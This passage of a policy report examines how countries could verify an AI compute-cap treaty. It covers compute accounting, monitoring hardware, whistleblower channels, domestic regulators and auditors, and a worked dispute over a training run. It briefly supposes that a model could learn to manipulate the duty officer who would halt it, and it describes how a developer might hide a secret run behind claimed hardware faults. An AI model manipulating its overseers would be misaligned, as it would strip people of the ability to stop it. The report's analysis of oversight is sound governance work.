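Scher and Thiergart's method for checking what the chips computed is called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that the chips had too little time left for an illegal run.

For example, a million chips running for 30 days provide 720 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 10^27 FLOP, equal to the hypothetical cap. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the time, the rest would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far too little to break the cap in one month, but it is five times the 10^25 threshold at which Country A might have to notify a run. The inspection could therefore support Country A's promise to stay under the cap while leaving in doubt whether it had notified every run above the threshold.

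To verify the record, inspectors could re-run part of the declared work and check whether they get the same result. Country A would have to let them use its code and data, which it would be reluctant to send to Country B. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides could guard, but these would still have to be built.

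Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart imagine groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but training a large model across many groups would be inefficient. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code, so this might suit a government that is willing to let them examine its wiring but not its models.

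Monitoring devices could reveal more. Baker and colleagues think security features inside AI chips could eventually reveal the most, though existing chips might need replacing and both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. Engineers could add traffic monitors or power sensors to chips already in service, but the strongest traffic monitors would need new hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years.

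Tests of the finished model raise a different problem, since Country B must know that it is testing the model Country A actually uses. Some chips can run approved code in a sealed environment that hides the model from the tester. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. Even a secure test may not settle the main question, because the science of testing AI models is still at an early stage.

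Both reports are optimistic overall. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, if they had enough political will and allowed physical access in place of unfinished technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but a plausible answer does not guarantee a working device, and their working paper had not been through formal peer review.

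### Interviews, informants and spies

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new equipment, but they depend most on Country A's laws. An engineer who described a secret project to a foreign inspector would normally be committing a crime. Country A would have to make a legal exception, and the engineer would have to believe that the government would respect it. A truly independent regulator or court could help protect the engineer. In a one-party state, the engineer would have much less protection at home and might need a way to report directly to an international body.

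National intelligence is the check that depends least on Country A's permission, but if Country B's spies find a violation, Country B may be unable to prove it to other governments without revealing how it knows. Baker and colleagues note that such evidence is harder for third parties to verify.

These methods also weaken the calculation's assumption that the layers of verification are independent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which is reasonable for a power sensor and a spy. However, interviews and whistleblower programmes both rely on the project's staff, so they could fail together if the staff were few and loyal. Inspections and monitoring devices both require Country A to admit foreigners, so it could stop both at once, though Country B would certainly notice.

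A draft treaty published on the book website If Anyone Builds It would ban some kinds of AI research and divide oversight between national and international bodies. Each country would have a domestic agency to explain the ban to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. This agency would be well placed to catch a disobedient laboratory. International staff could interview researchers. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, partly in case the government itself was cheating.

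Even with better detection, Country B must still decide how to respond to a violation. Country A has less reason to fear the inspectors if it expects Country B to overlook what they find. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That is too sweeping, since the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar and stopped sharing New START data after Russia broke that treaty.

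## The compliance bodies a national AGI project would need

Foreign checks would do most to convince Country B, but Country A's own institutions would still keep the chip records, halt illegal runs and interpret the treaty day to day. The history suggests six bodies, and none of the plans described earlier includes them all. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes versions of four: an internal compliance team, a board that can stop work, a special inspector general and a dissent channel. Belfield proposes the fifth, international inspection. The sixth, a panel for disputes over the treaty's meaning, is an inference from the fight over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Most of the suggestions below about whom each body should answer to are also inferences, drawn from the nuclear and arms control cases. Nobody has tried the whole arrangement.

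### A compliance office inside the project

The compliance office would work beside the engineers. It would receive the plan for each training run, the running total of operations and every fault report. It would draft Country A's declarations and could pause a run for a few hours.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever "effective compute" has grown by a set amount. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, so it tracks a model's abilities more closely than the raw count does. When the paper appeared in 2025, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests every time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's every time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's every time it grew sixfold. A treaty cap in FLOP doesn't account for better algorithms, so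 the office would have to track both raw and effective compute.

People in this office would learn of a violation early, but the project's head would control their careers, so they might keep quiet, as Rockwell did at Rocky Flats. The office should therefore send its figures to the regulator and its own managers at the same time, ideally straight from the machines.

American AI companies are about to try a private version of these bodies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. A state project should not hire its own auditors as these companies will, because it could then replace any auditor it dislikes.

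### A regulator that can stop a training run

Before any run above 10^25 FLOP, the project would send the regulator its plan and a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is acceptably safe. The regulator would grant or refuse a licence, track the total compute used during the run, and order a halt if the project broke the licence's terms. Belfield expects regulation of private companies to develop in roughly this way, moving from advance notice to approval and inspections of data centres.

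Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. The AEC's record is a good reason to keep the board outside the project's leadership and have it report to the legislature and the public. The board should also make separate findings on safety and on treaty compliance, because a carefully tested training run can still be larger than the treaty allows.

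A regulator that orders a halt needs a way to shut down the machines. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the data centre has no outside network connection, which rules out a remote switch. Instead, a duty officer would carry out any halt, and would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The regulator would need inspectors at the site with authority to give that officer orders. The lack of an outside connection would also make it hard to give foreign leaders the kill switches that Forethought proposes.

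The project's managers would object that a regulator could make them lose the race. A one-week halt would lengthen a month-long training run by about a quarter. Short legal deadlines would help, as would letting a run continue below the cap during a legal dispute. A pause is also less of a disadvantage under a treaty than in an open race, because Country B can't legally overtake Country A by training a bigger model. But this would do little to reassure Country A if it suspected Country B of cheating.

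The head of government would probably insist on the power to override the regulator. A clause like the presidential exemption in hazardous waste law could work if the president had to report each use to the legislature and the treaty partners within days. If the president could use it secretly, other governments would have almost no reason to trust the regulator's reports that it had found no violations.

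A president can also weaken an oversight body by leaving its seats empty, as the DNFSB's history shows. The president has more reason to fill the seats if the body issues licences, because without enough members it can't issue any and the project has to wait. But the president might fill them with supporters of the project.

Washington has no such regulator yet. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) adds that the Force is considering making AI developers report incidents. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Force will also include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, but neither is likely to order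 the president's own project to stop. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), which would be self-regulation even if it worked for private companies.

### Auditors who report to the legislature

The audit office would have the same access as the regulator and would also see the regulator's files. It would choose what to investigate but could not license or stop anything. It would send its full reports to a small committee of legislators with security clearances. It would also publish a short statement on whether it had seen everything it asked for and whether Country A's certificate was accurate.

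Existing auditors could do some of this work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and that the public can read each report, without the secret parts, within 60 days after Congress receives it. The Government Accountability Office has reviewed another urgent national project, the development of Covid-19 vaccines. But few people have experience in both AI and auditing.

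The president's dismissal of inspectors general in January 2025 suggests that the auditors should sit under the legislature. A president can't dismiss the head of GAO in the same way, because GAO belongs to Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. The auditors could therefore expose an illegal run but not halt it, so the regulator would have to be a separate body.

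Every extra person with access is a possible leak, as security officials would point out, but auditors could read the records on site and would rarely need the model's weights. The bigger danger may be that legislators who want to win the race might suppress an unfavorable report. If the auditors had to publish a statement by a fixed date, a missing statement would at least alert Country B.

### A panel for disputed meanings

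A standing panel of judges and technical experts could rule on questions about an AI treaty within ten days, whereas the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost eight years. The project, the regulator and the auditors could submit questions, and the foreign ministry could pass on questions from Country B. The panel would read the negotiating record and publish its answer as a general rule that leaves out the secret facts. Its rulings would bind Country A's officials but not Country B, which could still take the matter to a joint commission under the treaty.

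The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a partial American precedent. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven federal judges, who rule in secret on the government's requests for surveillance and usually hear only the government's side. The AI panel would have the same weakness unless the law gave someone the job of arguing for the stricter reading of the treaty.

It would also face constitutional problems. American federal courts decide real disputes and do not give advice, and they may refuse to hear a dispute between two offices that answer to the same president. One solution is to let the project's contractors appeal when the regulator refuses a licence, because a company can sue the government. Judges might still defer to national security claims. Congress could also forbid spending on any run that exceeds the cap by the panel's count, a safeguard like the one it used in 1987.

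### A protected channel for staff

A reporting channel for staff would take complaints from engineers and from the people who build data centres, buy chips and pay the bills. Baker and colleagues list these workers among those who might know about a hidden site. The channel's officials would assess each complaint and send credible ones to the regulator and the auditors, without needing permission from the project's managers.

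For technical disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the NRC's procedure for "differing professional opinions". A three-person panel, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case, and the complainant can appeal. In the AGI project, a surrogate could argue on behalf of an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

American whistleblower law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks may be hard to prove for AI. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Even that might not protect an engineer who reports a run that was over the cap but safe. To cover such reports, the law would have to protect people who report treaty violations whether or not anyone was in danger.

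Country A might watch who uses the channel. Baker and colleagues suggest that the country send many relevant employees on short visits of equal length to a building that the foreign inspectors guard, so that nobody stands out. There, an employee could check the official declarations on a supervised computer and report a false one without revealing any code, which would limit leaks. A small, loyal team could still keep a secret. A spy or an opponent of the project could also make false complaints to slow it down, so the officials would need to check a complaint before anyone stopped work for long.

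### Inspectors with foreign colleagues

Staff from both countries, or from an international agency, would check whether the totals Country A declared matched what they found at its data centres. They would report to both governments, as inspectors do through the joint agency ABACC. They would not need the power to stop a run if the treaty set out what happened after they reported a mismatch.

Leaks are a bigger problem with foreign inspectors than with domestic auditors. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing a method from the IAEA, whose inspectors read the logs of their measuring devices on site while the owner watches. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing but measure. Belfield describes a way to test whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing.

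The treaty should cover every large cluster of AI chips, whoever uses it, so that Country A can't keep inspectors out by calling its best data centres military sites. Military leaders would resist this strongly, and Country A might reject the whole agreement over it.

### Making independence visible abroad

A foreign government can read the law, count dismissals and see what the regulator publishes, even though it can't sit in on the regulator's meetings. The table compares five real bodies on features a foreign government could look for.

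| Feature | AEC | DNFSB | NRC | Britain's ONR | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | President and Senate; removal only for cause | President and Senate; seats left empty | President and Senate; removal only for cause in law, but a dismissal without stated cause in 2025 | Ministers appoint the board's outside members | Each government chooses half the commission |
| Secure multi-year funding | No, Congress voted it yearly | No, Congress votes it yearly | No, Congress votes it yearly and recovers most from fees | Partly, through operators' fees | No, it depends on the two governments |
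| Technical staff separate from the developers | No | Yes | Yes, though many first came from the AEC | Yes | No, most inspectors work in the nuclear industry |
| Access to secret work | Full, because it ran the work | Weapons plants, with disputes over records | Very little at weapons plants | Warhead factories, but not warhead design | Nuclear material, with special rules for submarine fuel |
| Publication | Experts' reactor reports from 1957 | Recommendations, minus secrets | Licensing decisions and most hearings | Annual reports, minus secrets | Yearly totals, but not the accounts |
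| Foreign review | None | None known | IAEA team in 2010 | IAEA teams, including one in 2019 | The IAEA makes its own measurements |
| Power to stop work | Yes, but over its own projects | No | Yes, at licensed sites | Yes | No |

ONR is the best domestic model of the five because it can both enter secret factories and stop work there, but it could not reassure a rival by itself. ABACC is the only one with foreign inspectors on its staff, and it is much weaker than ONR.

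Choosing members would be harder for an AI compliance body than for a nuclear safety board. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates to help presidents choose members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but there is less agreement on who counts as an expert on the dangers of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

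The U.S. Constitution may not allow Congress to protect the regulator's members from dismissal, which was the question in *Trump v. Slaughter*. If a president can dismiss them at will, Congress could still require the president to publish reasons for each dismissal, keep existing stop orders in force afterward, and refuse to fund unlicensed runs. These measures would not stop a president from appointing loyal replacements, but Country B would see the president doing so.

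The regulator's funding can be more secure. The law could give the regulator a fixed share of the project's budget for five years, so that it would grow with the project. This is probably legal, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Congress could fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau outside the yearly budget.

The project's managers would complain that so many bodies duplicate scarce expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may already have absorbed many or even most of the AI companies' employees, and suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Counting chips and reading meters does not require people who can build frontier models. The bodies could also share measurements, as Euratom and the IAEA do, and draw their own conclusions. The regulator would still need some first-rate engineers to judge safety cases. They should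 not be on loan from the project, because they would hesitate to offend the managers they would later return to. A no-return rule like Japan's would reduce the risk of capture but might also put off good recruits.

Foreign peer review could check for capture if Country A gave the reviewers more freedom than Japan did in 2007. The reviewers should choose their own questions and see a list of every licence the regulator has refused and every run it has stopped.

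### A disputed training run

Suppose Country A's project has a million chips that together perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second, the speed assumed earlier. It notifies Country B of a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which should take 26 days. On day 17, engineers find that a hardware fault has been corrupting the model. They go back to an earlier saved copy, repeat the lost steps, and then extend the run with further training.

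| Stage | Operations performed (10^26 FLOP) | Training that went into the surviving model (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault found, day 17 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Restart from the saved copy | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Cap reached if every operation counts, day 29 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Original plan finished, day 31 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Extension finished, day 33 | 11.5 | 9.7 |

The project has performed 1.15 × 10^27 operations, which is over the cap of 10^27. It argues that the steps it repeated after a chip broke should not count, which would bring the total down to 9.7 × 10^26. The cap exists to limit how capable models become, and repeating those steps does not make a model more capable.

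This is a reasonable argument, but the treaty forbids Country A to "carry out" a run above the cap, and the chips did carry out the lost steps. The project's reading would also be easy to abuse. A developer could train the last part of a model three times with different data, keep the best version and claim the other two were faults.

The nearest real rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should count training computation under the EU's AI Act. Companies should include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, and any further training would clearly count. But the guidelines do not mention steps repeated after a fault, so they do not settle the question. The project could point out that companies may leave out computation spent recalculating intermediate results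 to save memory. Country B could answer that companies must count the computation behind synthetic training data even if they throw most of the data away.

The two counting methods the European Commission accepts could also give different answers. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, speed and level of use. This includes the repeated steps and gives 1.15 × 10^27. The other multiplies the model's size by the amount of training data, and would give 9.7 × 10^26 if a project counted only the data behind the surviving version. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses both and the need for standard methods.

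Companies may also use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. A declared figure of 9 × 10^26 could therefore mean a true figure of 1.17 × 10^27, which is more than the whole disputed run. That margin may be acceptable for deciding which companies have extra duties, but it would make a hard cap almost meaningless. Under a treaty, the project should have to show that even its highest plausible estimate is below the limit.

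Under self-certification, the project's lawyer would choose the lower count and a minister would certify that the largest run was 9.7 × 10^26, and neither would have to lie. Country B might notice from the site's power use that the chips had been busy for 33 days instead of 26, work out the higher total and accuse Country A. Country A would say that the details were secret, and by then its armed forces could be using the model.

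With the proposed bodies in place, the compliance office would send the regulator a new forecast on day 17 that the original plan alone would take 1.08 × 10^27 operations. The regulator would let the run continue but order it to pause at 9.5 × 10^26, slightly below the cap to allow for metering error. The project would reach that point on day 27, so the panel would have ten days to rule without delaying it.

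The auditors would check that the fault was real. An engineer might report through the staff channel that it was real, but that managers had rolled the training back further than necessary to try a better mix of data. The foreign inspectors would worry that a false story about repeated steps could hide a secret run. The repeated work came to 1.8 × 10^26 operations, 18 times the threshold for notifying Country B. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat could claim to have done the same work more often than it did, and suggest that inspectors look for duplicates and require them to be rare. The inspectors could re-run short samples from both the abandoned version and its replacement. If the project had deleted the abandoned version, they couldn't tell a fault from a secret run.

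The panel would probably rule that every operation counts toward the cap, because that reading fits the treaty's wording and is harder to abuse. The regulator would then let the run continue to just below the cap. The surviving model would get at most 8.2 × 10^26 operations of training, about 9 per cent less than planned, with no extension. The project could ask for an exception through the joint commission, but Country B would want the same right. Next time, the project would plan a smaller run and leave room for faults.

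The president might instead dismiss the regulator's members on day 26 and tell the project to continue. The stop order would still be in force, and the foreign inspectors' meters would show within days that the total had passed the cap.
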